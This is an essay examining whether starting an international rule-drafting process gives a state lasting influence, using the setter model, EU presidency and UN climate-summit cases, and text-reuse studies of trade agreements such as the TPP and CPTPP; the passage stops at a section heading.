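# Does starting an international rule-drafting process give a state lasting influence over the rules?

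## What counts as starting a rule, and what counts as lasting influence

International rule-drafting is the process by which states agree on shared standards of conduct, from binding treaties to voluntary principles. A government or international body starts the process by proposing a treaty, calling a conference or circulating a text. Governments often compete to do this because they expect that whoever starts the process will shape what the rules require, and will continue to shape it for years afterwards. That expectation may hold only under certain conditions or not at all.

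States are competing to lead the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the UK would host the first global summit on AI safety. He wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation (UK government, *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). Ruwitch (2026), in *Who should regulate global AI?*, described a Chinese bid to lead AI regulation worldwide. Brookings analysts, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), also saw China as seeking to build alternative institutions for regulating AI. In the United States, a May 2026 article in the national-security outlet War on the Rocks urged the government to help shape multilateral AI frameworks instead of rejecting them as limits on its sovereignty. The common worry is that a state that stays out will have to follow rules written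 by others.

### Treaties, soft law and custom

A norm is a shared standard of conduct for states or companies, whether legally binding or not. Its legal form affects how much its initiator can hope to gain.

A treaty is the strongest kind of international rule. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. An agreement's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that conventions, charters and protocols can all be treaties, and so can a "declaration" if the states meant to bind themselves by it.

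Soft law means written international commitments that are not legally binding, such as principles and codes of conduct. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is trying to define such agreements. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the drafting committee's provisional definition, which is a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee chose the words "as such" because such an agreement can still have legal consequences. Some members noted that it may count as evidence of how states read a binding treaty.

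Customary international law needs no agreed text. The International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) defines it as a general practice that states accept as law. This acceptance, called opinio juris, is a state's belief that the practice is legally required. Warships generally salute one another at sea, but their governments consider this a courtesy, so it is not a legal rule. Governments also refrain from arresting foreign ambassadors, and because they believe the law forbids such arrests, that practice is a legal rule.

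An initiator may hope that soft law will become customary law. The CAVV, the committee that advises the Dutch government on international law, agrees with the Commission that a resolution of an international organisation "cannot, of itself, create a rule of customary international law", though it may provide evidence of one or help one to develop. Whether soft law becomes custom therefore depends on what many other states do and believe, which the resolution's author does not control.

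### From proposal to interpretation

A treaty usually starts with a proposal to an organisation or a group of states. If they accept it, they agree on a mandate, which fixes the subject of the talks and often the voting rules. Someone then writes a draft, which delegations amend, commonly by putting square brackets around words they cannot accept. They negotiate until the brackets are gone.

Adoption then fixes the wording. Under the Vienna Convention, every state that took part in the drafting must consent, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule. The state that started the process can therefore be outvoted. Adoption does not yet bind any state. A state that signs subject to later ratification is obliged only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It accepts the treaty's obligations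 when it ratifies, often after its parliament approves. A state that missed the talks can join by accession, where the treaty allows it, with the same legal effect. It may also be able to attach a reservation, a statement excluding or altering particular provisions for itself. The treaty enters into force on the conditions written into it, typically once a set number of states have joined. Soft law skips most of these steps, and governments that endorse a text may or may not act on it.

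Interpretation starts once the text is in use and has no end date. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and to take account of later agreements and practice among the parties. The drafting record is only a supplementary aid, used to confirm a reading or to determine the meaning when the result would otherwise be obscure or absurd. Having written a clause therefore does little to help a state establish a meaning it intended privately.

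### Six jobs that people call "starting"

An invented case shows how loosely people use the word "start". Suppose several governments want rules for crewless cargo ships. Aldia formally asks a UN agency to open negotiations. The agency moves slowly, so Borvia invites twenty like-minded governments to a preparatory meeting and leaves out two large shipping nations. Corland offers its capital as the venue for the formal conference. The delegates elect a Dravian diplomat to run the sessions. Lawyers from Estmar write the draft that everyone else amends, and Falkan pays for the secretariat and for the travel of delegations that could not otherwise afford to come.

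| Role | What the state does | State | What the role gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Formally asks an existing organisation to open negotiations | Aldia | A say in the subject and the terms of the request |
| Convener | Gathers the participants itself and chooses whom to invite | Borvia | Control over who is in the room |
| Host | Provides the venue | Corland | Publicity, and often its city's name on the text |
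| Chair | Runs the meetings, as a rotating presidency such as that of the G7 does | Dravia | Control over the order of business |
| Penholder | Writes the draft that the others amend | Estmar | The starting wording |
| Funder | Pays for the process | Falkan | Some say over who can afford to attend |

Only Aldia and Borvia are initiators, meaning states or bodies that get a drafting process started. Yet newspapers would probably call the result the "Corland Convention", and Estmar may well have influenced its wording more than anyone else. Real governments often hold several of these roles at once, which makes it easy to credit an outcome to the wrong role. Britain, for example, both convened and hosted its 2023 summit.

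The chair's position is easy to overrate or underrate. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, says that chairs manage the agenda, broker deals and represent the group. But Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, argue from global climate talks that a chair needs the negotiating parties' agreement to go beyond procedure and mediate on substance.

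In the UN Security Council, the "penholder" is the member that leads the drafting on a given subject. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) treats the role as also affecting who leads the negotiations. Nobody appoints the penholders. France, the United Kingdom and the United States largely took the role for themselves, according to SCProcedure, a website on the Council's working methods. The arrangement grew out of their rivalry. In the years around 2000, Council members would race to circulate the first preliminary draft. This is good evidence that experienced diplomats think writing the first draft brings influence, but weaker evidence that it does.

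Some powerful states seem to see little value in drafting. *Why not hold the pen?* (2026), a conference paper, notes that Russia and China write very few Security Council resolutions, although SCProcedure's *2026 Security Council Penholders / Lead Countries* (2026) lists China as the lead on the UN mission in Afghanistan. The paper's reasons for avoiding the job are that drafting takes effort, that a failed negotiation reflects badly on whoever led it, and that a state may think leading would compromise its sovereignty. One could add that Russia and China hold vetoes, so they can block a text they dislike without drafting anything.

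### Influence as a difference

Content influence is the difference between the final text and the text that would have emerged if someone else, or no one, had started the process. If Aldia proposes a ban on crewless tankers and the final treaty contains one, that doesn't show that Aldia influenced the treaty, because the ban might have been there anyway.

Suppose Aldia also supplied the first draft, and 15 of its 20 clauses (75%) survive. Twelve of those 15 came from an older shipping treaty, and Borvia would have copied the same 12 if it had moved first. Compared with a process that Borvia started, Aldia's influence on the content is three clauses, plus any clause that Borvia would have added and Aldia left out. Compared with no process at all, it is the whole treaty. Both answers are correct, so a claim about influence means little unless the reader knows which alternative it assumes.

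Lasting influence is content influence that lasts in three senses: the wording survives into the final text and later agreements, states adopt it, and it keeps its meaning when governments and courts apply it. Influence can last in one sense but not another. A treaty can preserve every word of a draft but attract almost no ratifications, or it can gain a hundred parties that then interpret its central term in a way the drafter opposed.

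### The claim as four premises

The belief that starting a process brings lasting influence is really an argument with four premises:

1. The initiator controls the first draft.
2. The draft survives negotiation.
3. Enough states adopt the result.
4. The result keeps the meaning the initiator gave it.

Each premise can sound likely even when the conclusion is not. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four holding would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. At 90% each, it would be about 66%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a government can be reasonably confident about every step and still too confident about the outcome.

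The organisation that receives a state's proposal may assign the first draft to a committee, a secretariat or a rival, although the proposer's control of that draft is the premise people most often take for granted. Even a state that writes the draft may gain less than it expects. *Is There a First-Drafter Advantage in M&A?* (2019), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports only a limited advantage in company mergers, in terms that are complex, hard to price and left to the lawyers, even though merger lawyers treat the power of the first draft as an article of faith. A merger has far fewer parties than most treaties, so the comparison is loose. If it holds at all, a state that writes the draft would probably do better on technical definitions than on the headline commitments that ministers argue about.

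Whether the draft survives depends heavily on the other states' outside options. A state's outside option is what it is left with if it rejects the text, including any rival agreement it already belongs to. Suppose Borvia already belongs to a regional shipping pact that works well. It can demand changes and walk away if it doesn't get them, whereas a state with no such pact has to accept more of what Aldia offers.

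A treaty's entry-into-force clause formally sets how many states are enough for adoption. For a norm to take hold more widely, Stimmer (2025), in *Persistence of Alternate Endings*, cites a threshold from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink of about one third of states, including the "critical states" without which the norm cannot achieve its aim. One third of the UN's 193 members is about 65. Including the critical states can matter more than reaching that number, since a treaty on crewless ships would achieve little if only landlocked countries joined.

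Survival and adoption can also conflict, because an initiator may have to give up parts of its draft to get more countries to sign. The Council of Europe, a European human-rights organisation, produced the first binding international treaty on AI, and researchers at the policy institute GPPi studied the compromises that went into it. They concluded that exemptions for national security and for the regulation of private companies would probably weaken the treaty's effect, but that the same compromises made it accessible to more countries.

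On the meaning of rules, Stimmer separates disagreement over which rule applies to a situation from disagreement over what action the rule permits or requires. In 2015 the Security Council passed Resolution 2249 on the Islamic State group. The United States, Britain and France treated it as authorising strikes in Syria. Russia and China read the same text and disagreed, and the strikes went ahead. Stimmer argues that none of the Council's five permanent members can fix the meaning of a norm alone, because each needs other important states to accept its reading or else faces consequences for holding out. States sometimes hand the question to a court or an expert body, and the initiator may then have no more say than anyone else.

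### Testing the premises, and what misleads

The obvious test is to compare the initiator's opening draft with the final text and sort the provisions into those kept intact, weakened, dropped or added by other states. If there is no draft, a speech or formal proposal can be used instead. The next step is to look at who joined and who now settles disputes over what the rules mean.

Researchers can also automate part of the comparison. Text reuse is the share of an agreement's wording that also appears in an earlier agreement, and the same arithmetic works on a draft and its final version:

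text reuse = (word sequences in the later text that also occur in the earlier one) ÷ (all word sequences in the later text)

Measuring influence by the share of three-word sequences that stay the same is quick and hard to manipulate, but it misses changes in legal force. If "shall" becomes "should" in the clause "Each state shall inspect every crewless ship that enters one of its ports", eight of its eleven three-word sequences stay the same, a score of 73%, but inspection is no longer obligatory. Standard phrases also inflate the score because almost every treaty shares them. For both reasons, someone still has to read the clauses.

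Even a careful reading can mislead about cause, mainly because strong states start more processes and also get more of what they want in processes that others start. Suppose there are ten negotiations, each between one strong and one weak state, and the strong state wins 70% of the disputed clauses no matter who started. If the strong state starts eight of the ten, initiators win 62% of disputed clauses on average and the other side wins 38%. Starting the process contributed nothing to that 24-point gap. A fairer comparison would look at the same state in talks it started and in talks it joined, or at weak initiators facing strong opponents.

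Governments are also unlikely to propose treaties on topics where they expect to lose, so the record overrepresents winnable causes. Proposals that fail early may leave no final text to study. The remedy is to count failed proposals too, where any trace of them remains.

Finally, a state that wants a treaty with its name on it may request only what the others already accept, and its draft will then pass almost unchanged. High survival in that case is a sign that the state predicted well what the others would accept. Clauses that somebody opposed at the start are more informative, so it matters to know what the other delegations wanted before the draft reached them. Bluffing distorts the record in the opposite direction, because a state that asks for twice what it needs will seem to have lost half even if it got everything it needed.

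Five processes have left enough of a record to compare opening positions with outcomes: the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, the later UN Convention against Cybercrime, the Tallinn Manual on how international law applies to cyber operations, the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI. They differ in who proposed the process, who convened it and who drafted the text, so comparing them can show which role led to lasting influence.

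## Setting the agenda and chairing the talks

Political scientists have a simple model of the advantage of making the proposal, based on American school budgets. In many districts a school board proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. The standard theory of voting predicts a result that suits the median voter, the one in the middle, because candidates compete to offer what that voter wants. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that a school board has no such competition, because residents can't put a different budget on the ballot. If they vote no, they get whatever the law prescribes instead, which may be last year's budget or nothing at all. A resident who wants a moderate budget will therefore vote for a large one if the alternative is a closed school.

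Romer and Rosenthal called the board the agenda setter. In their model, the legal fall-back has the same role as a state's outside option in treaty talks.

### The model in numbers

Suppose the possible outcomes of a negotiation lie on a line from 0 (no obligations) to 10 (very strict ones). The initiator wants 9. One other state has to consent, and it wants 6. Each state cares only about how far the outcome is from the point it wants.

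Suppose first that no agreement means 2. That is four steps from 6, so the other state will accept anything up to four steps away, from 2 to 10. If the initiator can present a text that nobody may change, it proposes 9 and gets it. Now suppose the other state already belongs to a regional agreement, so that no new agreement means 5. It will accept only 5 to 7, and the initiator can do no better than 7. (At 7 the other state is indifferent, and the example follows Romer and Rosenthal in assuming that it then says yes.)

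If the other state may amend the text, it changes the number to 6. The initiator prefers 6 to both 2 and 5, so it agrees, and the result is 6 in both cases.

| No agreement means | The other state accepts | Result if nobody can amend | Result if anyone can amend | What control of the text is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
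| 6 | only 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The amendment rule therefore determines whether a state gains from initiating, and how much it gains depends on the outcome the other side faces without an agreement. If that outcome is between 3 and 6, the initiator gets 12 minus that number. If it is below 3, the initiator gets 9, the outcome it wants most, and has no reason to ask for more. If it is between 6 and 9, it stays in place because any change would hurt one of the two states. Lecturers at the University of Warwick teach this last result as the model's prediction of inertia. They also cover a related model in which a committee divides a fixed sum, and there too the proposer does better when nobody can amend the proposal.

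Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test using Oregon school districts. Each district could spend a certain amount without asking voters, and that amount depended on what it had spent in 1916. If school boards had agenda power, districts with a low 1916 figure should spend more, because their voters faced a worse alternative to the board's proposal. If proposals competed freely, the 1916 figure should make no difference.

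Romer and Rosenthal also applied the model to a plan to make US federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. The plan's supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal thought it might raise spending on popular programmes, because an agency could then threaten Congress with having no programme at all. Similarly, a state that initiates rule-drafting benefits when other states have nothing to fall back on. A government can therefore weaken a rival's initiative just by keeping its own alternative alive, even if few states ever join it.

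Most international talks need more than one state's consent. If a third state wants 4 and no agreement means 2, that state accepts anything from 2 to 6. The initiator can ignore it and still get 9 if a majority is enough, but gets only 6 under consensus. If no agreement means 5 instead, the third state accepts 3 to 5 and the second accepts 5 to 7. Consensus then allows only 5, so the initiator gains nothing, whereas it could have got 7 with a majority.

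These results depend on strong assumptions. Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote, with a setter who knows exactly what the voters want and voters who don't trade favours. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (1990) that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process".

The setter can gain a great deal if there is more than one vote. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let the setter make a series of proposals, each adapted to the result of the last vote. Suppose three members share 10 units, with none for the setter and 5 each for A and B. The setter first proposes 6 for A and 4 for itself, and the two of them outvote B. It then proposes 1 for B and 9 for itself, and the two of them outvote A. In the model, the setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting point even though voters look ahead,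 provided that the range of possible policies is rich enough. I would be careful about applying this result to treaty talks, because a state with a veto can refuse any step that leaves it worse off, so the setter can't play the others off against each other in this way.

### What a chair can do with the job

Almost no international negotiation lets a proposer present a text that others may not amend. The nearest equivalent is a compromise the chair proposes in the final hours, when delegations have no time to reopen it. The chair therefore often fits the role of agenda setter better than the state that asked for the talks.

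Tallberg describes chairs as agenda managers, brokers and representatives, and explains why governments that guard their authority give anyone these powers. Large talks accumulate too many issues. When states disagree about several things at once, every proposal can lose to some other proposal and the talks can continue without a decision, so someone has to set the order of business. States also hide how far they would compromise, because revealing their limit invites others to push them to it. They can then miss a deal that everyone would accept, but a chair who hears each side in private can find it. Finally, a group that has to deal with outsiders needs someone to speak for it.

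The chair controls procedure, deciding how often and in what format delegations meet, whether they work from competing proposals or a single text, who speaks, when to vote and how to summarise the results. The chair also has privileged information, because delegations reveal their negotiating limits in confidence and the secretariat supplies technical and legal knowledge that would take each state much effort to gather alone.

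In the numerical example, suppose the initiator doesn't know whether the other state's outside option is 2 or 5. If it proposes 9 and the outside option is 5, the talks fail. A proposal of 7 passes either way, so a cautious initiator proposes 7. A chair who has learned in private that the outside option is 2 can safely propose 9.

Tallberg sees the chair's influence as coming in two steps. The chair first helps the parties reach a deal at all, and then, among the deals they would all accept, steers them towards the one that suits its own state. How far it can go depends on the rules:

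- Majority voting leaves more possible deals to choose from than unanimity, so it gives the chair more room.
- The chair can promote its own proposals more easily where every state may table them. Where one body alone has that right, the chair has to persuade that body first.
- A rotating chair, such as the G7 presidency that Japan held in 2023, enjoys some tolerance, because every member knows its own turn will come.
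- When states elect a chair, they can choose one from a country with moderate or weak preferences, and they can add term limits or a co-chair.
- An international official in the chair tends to favour the organisation's aims and no particular government.

### The German and French presidencies

Tallberg, in *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* (2006), tested the theory on six negotiations that EU governments chaired between 1999 and 2002. The presidency of the Council, where ministers from the member states meet, passed to a new government every six months. Most earlier researchers doubted that it brought much power, and a former head of the Council's legal service called it a responsibility without power. The presidency had no formal right to propose laws, inherited business and outside events filled its agenda, and other governments expected it to be neutral.

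Tallberg chose cases in which the presiding government's position was at one end of the range of opinion, where influence is harder to achieve but easier to detect. For each case he asked whether the result would have been the same if a government with different preferences had been in the chair, which is the comparison needed to identify influence over content.

His clearest example of a chair keeping something off the agenda is a directive that would have made carmakers pay for recycling old cars. Germany held the presidency in the first half of 1999, and its environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, had named the directive a key goal. The journalist Renée Cordes reported that Trittin delayed the decision in March after intense lobbying by Volkswagen's chief executive. In June the German presidency blocked the directive. Cordes described anger among other governments at an apparent trade, in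 which Britain helped block the directive and Germany supported Britain in opposing resale royalties for artists.

Finland then took over the presidency, and the directive soon passed. According to *EU: agreement reached on end-of-life car directive*, a report on the environmental news site edie, Germany voted against it and the Dutch abstained, but the other member states had enough votes to pass it. The compromise did delay some deadlines, including the one for the recycling targets, which moved from 2005 to 2006. The European Parliament's *End-of-life vehicles. ELV Directive* (1999) records the European Commission's view that the Council's text was in some respects less stringent than the original proposal. In the final deal, the European Parliament and the Council postponed producers' liability for existing cars by a further year, to 2007.

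The chair clearly gave Germany a delay of some months, but I'm less sure that it explains the softer deadlines. Germany would have opposed the directive whether or not it held the chair, and Cordes reported that it could have formed a blocking minority with France and Britain. Some of the dates also moved after Germany had left the chair.

Tallberg's other German case is the Agenda 2000 talks on reforming the EU's budget, and his French case is the talks on reforming EU institutions that ended at the Nice summit in December 2000. He concludes that both governments used the private meetings meant to help them broker a deal to steer the talks towards the outcome they preferred.

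The hardest question at Nice was how many Council votes each country should have. According to Brookings' *The Nice Summit*, German reunification had revived French fears of a larger and more assertive neighbour, and Germany wanted more weight in the EU's institutions. As chair, France alternated full sessions, working dinners, adjournments and "confessionals", in which it met one delegation at a time. B2's *Nice's big loser Europe?* (2000) reports that foreign diplomats admired these tactics at first but found them muddled and incoherent a few days later. The treaty still gave France and Germany 29 votes each, although Germany had by far the larger population.

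France could probably have kept equal votes with Germany even without chairing the talks. The two countries already had equal votes before Nice, and would have kept them if the talks had failed. Any treaty change also needed France's agreement. In the terms of the model, France had an excellent outside option and a veto. The result didn't last indefinitely, because the later Lisbon Treaty replaced these weights with a rule based partly on population, which took effect in 2014.

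The Lisbon Treaty also reduced the presidency's role. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, a review of the research, explains that from 2009 a separate president ran the summits of national leaders and a new foreign-policy representative took over most of the external role. The rotating presidency kept the day-to-day management of most ministers' meetings. The review separates the power to schedule business from the power to shape proposals, which helps explain the two cases above. Germany used its scheduling power to delay the recycling directive, but that power ended with its term. If a chair gets its wording into a treaty, other states must negotiate to remove it.

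### Copenhagen and Cancún

The 2009 UN climate summit in Copenhagen ended without an agreed text. A year later, in Cancún, many of the same negotiators dealt with the same issues and reached agreement. Monheim (2015), in *The management of multilateral negotiations*, set out to explain the difference. He interviewed 55 people for about an hour each, including senior negotiators from every coalition, UN officials, organisers from the host governments and observers.

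Denmark, which chaired the Copenhagen talks, had privately prepared a compromise draft, and this "Danish text" leaked in the first week. Other delegations thought that writing the negotiating text was their job, and the leak damaged their trust in the chair. The Danish team had already lost its chief adviser because of rivalry between the climate ministry and the prime minister's office. Near the end, some 30 leaders worked on a deal while about 90 others waited outside. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then settled the compromise among themselves. When it reached the full conference, the excluded countries objected to how it had been made, and the conference only "took note" of it. In the final hours the Danish prime minister told delegates that he didn't know "your rules". Every interviewee said that the process had not been transparent, and 97% called it exclusive.

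Mexico did almost the opposite. Its officials repeatedly said there was "no Mexican text", opened the small meetings to anyone who wanted to join, and consulted countries that had felt ignored in Copenhagen. Among interviewees, 76% called the Cancún process transparent and 87% called it inclusive. The Mexican foreign minister did release a compromise text on the last day, and delegates gave her a standing ovation.

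This comparison is very weak evidence of influence over content. Monheim (2016), in *The 'power of process'*, asks whether the organisers' management raises or lowers the probability of agreement. The substance of the Cancún agreement built on the compromise that the United States and the four emerging economies had reached in Copenhagen. Mexico succeeded by getting other countries' bargain accepted. Monheim holds that even a perfect process can't persuade countries to act against their interests.

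The closing session was a partial exception. Bolivia alone opposed the package, and the Mexican foreign minister ruled that consensus existed anyway. If she had treated Bolivia's objection as a veto, the other states would have had to change the text or leave without one. A trusted chair can therefore sometimes decide whose consent is necessary, which matters a great deal in the setter model.

The evidence on the chance of agreement is better, though I would discount it somewhat because the interviewees knew how each summit had ended, and people tend to remember the process of a failed meeting as worse than it was. Failure in Copenhagen also made governments more anxious to avoid a second one, as Monheim acknowledges. But he makes a good case that power and interests hardly changed within a year, so they can't explain much of the difference in outcome. Later organisers took the lesson seriously.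 The Fridtjof Nansen Institute's *How France Delivered COP21* attributes Copenhagen's failure to procedure and describes how France designed the 2015 Paris summit to avoid repeating it.

### Neutral chairs and states that leave the pen to others

Tallberg's theory assumes that chairs are opportunists. In the same article he also sets out a rival view, in which chairs mostly want to do what others consider proper, which is to be impartial. They gain influence through legitimacy and good arguments, and lose it by taking sides. Copenhagen fits this view rather well, since the presidency lost much of its authority because of the Danish draft. Walker and Biedenkopf compared Copenhagen with Paris and found that the parties' consent to a chair mediating on substance depends on whether they believe the chair is competent and acts in everyone's interest. A government that wants to use the chair for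 itself therefore has to keep that trust, which limits how much it can gain.

The decision rule further limits a chair's influence. Much of Tallberg's evidence comes from the EU, where many decisions need only a qualified majority, whereas the UN climate talks work by consensus. Tallberg expects a chair to have much less room under consensus, and the three-state example above leads to the same conclusion. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied four cases of UN chairs, also treat decision rules as one of the main influences on what a chair can achieve, alongside its mandate and resources. Where states elect the chair, they have the most reason to pass over a government with strong views on the subject.

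Russia and China seldom act as penholders on the UN Security Council, which is a different kind of counter-evidence. Their vetoes are part of the reason. The setter model also suggests that a permanent member able to insist on amendments will get something close to the resolution it wants, whoever writes the first draft. Writing that draft probably matters more to an elected member, which has no veto to back up its demands.

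*Why not hold the pen?* (2026) starts from the view that drafters can significantly influence a resolution's content. It lists their gains as a say over the agenda, a chance to display their position, and information about the other states. A state that wants these gains without all the burdens of drafting can share the work, for example by leading the negotiations while someone else writes the first draft. In the African Union, member states leave much of the drafting to international officials or independent experts.

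This work explains why governments decline to draft, so it is only indirect evidence of how much drafting achieves. Still, if drafting reliably brought large gains, it would be odd for two of the Council's five permanent members to leave it so often to their rivals. A direct test would measure how much of the drafter's wording survives, as studies of text reuse do for trade agreements.

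## Writing the first draft: evidence from trade agreements

Trade agreements are the easiest place to measure how much of a drafter's wording survives, because governments have signed hundreds of them on similar subjects and published the texts. Negotiators usually keep their opening drafts secret, so researchers use the agreements a state signed earlier as a stand-in for what it asked for, assuming that a government would like its next treaty to resemble its last one.

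### How researchers count copied text

Suppose an old treaty contains the sentence "Each party shall allow foreign ships to enter its ports without delay", and a new treaty repeats it but adds "unless its government objects" at the end. A computer program looks for identical runs of words of a minimum length, usually five or six words, so that common phrases such as "of the" don't count as copying. Here it finds a run of 12 words in the new 16-word sentence, so 75% of that sentence comes from the old treaty.

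If researchers divide by the length of the old sentence instead, they get 100%, because all of it reappears. Jaccard similarity divides the number of different pieces of text that two documents share by the number of different pieces that occur in either. The old sentence has 8 five-word sequences and the new one has 12, including all 8 from the old one, so the result is 67%. The same pair of sentences gives three different figures, so results from studies that use different measures are not directly comparable.

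Text-similarity scores don't show whether a few added words cancel an obligation, and this can matter in real treaties. In *How much of the Transpacific Partnership is in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement?*, Alschner and Panford-Walsh (2019) compared the two agreements chapter by chapter. The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade deal among twelve Pacific states, and the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) is the successor to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The chapters on government purchasing were 79% similar, more than any other pair. But one paragraph in the USMCA limits its chapter to the United States and Mexico, so Canada has no obligations under it.

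The count can also understate copying. Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, compare a promise on labour rights that appears in two American agreements. The two versions differ only in small details, such as "its law" versus "domestic law", but they score 0.65 on a scale where 1 means identical.

### Most agreements are largely copies

In 2008 Canada signed a trade agreement with Peru whose annexes on government purchasing included a "Schedule of Colombia". This was evidently a copying error, since Canada was negotiating with Colombia around the same time and signed that agreement a week later. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, checked how common such copying is. They compared each of 211 two-party agreements signed from 1954 to 2009 with every earlier agreement in the set, 22,351 comparisons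 in all, and counted runs of at least five identical words.

On average, a trade agreement shared 58% of its text with its closest match. The median was 69%, and the most common range was 85% to 89%. Albania's 2003 agreements with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova were 99% the same. Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019) reprints the abstract of the published study, which covers several hundred agreements, at least a hundred of which take 80% or more of their content from a single earlier treaty. Copying was most common among governments with little negotiating capacity, which rely on existing templates, and among powerful states that want to spread their preferred rules.

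These figures probably overstate how much copying goes on in major negotiations. The 2015 study left out the longest treaties because the software couldn't process them, and many of the heaviest copiers were central and eastern European countries that signed a series of short agreements in the 1990s.

Allee and Elsig also found that governments mostly copied from their own earlier agreements. They suggest three possible reasons: the country that signed both agreements may be imposing its terms, it may have an unintended first-mover advantage because it already has a text, or copying may save work. The heavily copied agreements usually resembled their second- and third-closest matches almost as much as their closest, often at 80% or more. A new agreement might therefore have looked much the same if its closest match had never existed, so high text reuse doesn't show that any single earlier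 treaty had much influence on the content.

Peacock and colleagues tested whether states copy treaty clauses for convenience or because of the influence of powerful states. They examined labour and environmental clauses in 348 agreements from 1989 to 2009, and treated two agreements as linked if their clauses scored at least 0.5 for similarity. If two agreements had no member in common, the odds of a link were about 80% lower for labour clauses and 88% lower for environmental ones. States were more likely to copy clauses that were already popular. Whether both agreements included a rich country made no significant difference. Peacock and colleagues conclude that states copy mainly because it takes less effort and because they already know what the words will mean in practice. They acknowledge that most of these clauses are vague and hard to enforce, so a powerful state had little reason to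 fight over them. The result is therefore a better guide to soft law than to binding rules on tariffs or patents.

Morin, Blümer and colleagues (2019), in *Kick-starting diffusion*, identified 259 kinds of environmental provision in 685 trade agreements and counted how often each one reappeared after its first use. Provisions that first appeared in an agreement between countries on different continents later appeared in 18 to 20 more agreements than the others did. The economic power of the country that introduced a provision did not make it spread further.

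The finding about power is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had to guess who introduced each provision. They first assumed it was the largest economy in the agreement, then the member with the best environmental record. For the 2013 agreement between China and Switzerland, that means China under the first assumption and Switzerland under the second. Their evidence on content is more direct. Provisions that protect a government's freedom to regulate spread widely, while provisions requiring other countries to match a standard did not have this advantage. A drafter's text seems to spread most when it gives other governments something they want.

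### Four states start the TPP and a fifth writes it

The TPP grew out of a trade agreement that Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2005. The United States joined after the 2008 financial crisis, and Alschner and Panford-Walsh note that its entry changed the nature of the talks. Twelve states signed the TPP in February 2016. A month earlier, President Obama had told Congress that "With TPP, China does not set the rules" in the region. Pacific Forum's *Yes, TPP is about who writes the rules* treats this as the strongest rationale for the deal.

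The political scientists Todd Allee and Andrew Lugg tested whether the United States had set the rules of the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), in a study quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Who Wrote the TPP?* They compared the TPP with 74 agreements that its members had signed before, and the ten most similar were all American. The investment chapter reproduced 80% of the language of earlier American investment chapters, more than 7,500 words. That percentage is a share of the earlier chapters' text, not of the TPP chapter. According to Morin and colleagues, only one provision in the environment chapter, on fisheries, had no precedent in an earlier agreement.

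The four founders therefore started the process, but a state that joined later supplied most of the recognisable wording. The founders presumably wanted a larger trade area that included the United States, and they may have got it despite having little say over the text of the rules.

The attraction of the American market is one explanation for why the other eleven states accepted American language. Another is that six of them (Australia, Canada, Chile, Mexico, Peru and Singapore) had already accepted similar language in earlier trade agreements with the United States, so accepting it again required little of them. The blog adds that a trade agreement "can say a lot in a very small space", so a heavily copied agreement can still contain important concessions.

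### What the eleven kept and what they suspended

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in January 2017. The remaining eleven states signed the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) in March 2018. It consists of the original TPP and a nine-page document that incorporates it and lists the exceptions, according to the Asian Trade Centre, a Singapore consultancy. The ministers' statement of November 2017, reproduced in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Texts Show Suspended IP Provisions* (2017), left four issues open. The first list had 20 suspended items and the final number was 22, according to *CPTPP vs TPP*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry.

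The suspended items include:

- claims by foreign investors over their contracts with a government or the permits it gave them, as Global Affairs Canada's *Annex II* records
- parts of the rules on express shipments and delivery services
- a provision on medicines that would have required administrative changes at Pharmac, the agency that buys New Zealand's medicines
- many of the disputed articles on intellectual property, including a longer copyright term

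The eleven remaining countries kept nearly everything else. Asian Trade Centre's *CPTPP suspensions* lists the opening of markets for services and investment, most changes to customs procedures and most of the tariff cuts among the provisions they kept. American wording thus governs trade among these countries, even though the United States withdrew and its exporters don't receive the tariff cuts.

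Measured by text reuse, the CPTPP is almost entirely a copy of the TPP because it retains all of the earlier text. *CPTPP suspensions explained*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), says that the suspended provisions remain part of the agreement but do not apply under international law until the members decide otherwise by consensus. In the terms of the setter model, suspension is now the default, and any member that prefers it can keep it in place. If the United States returned, it would need every member's consent to revive the clauses it had obtained.

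### The same clauses with the United States back at the table

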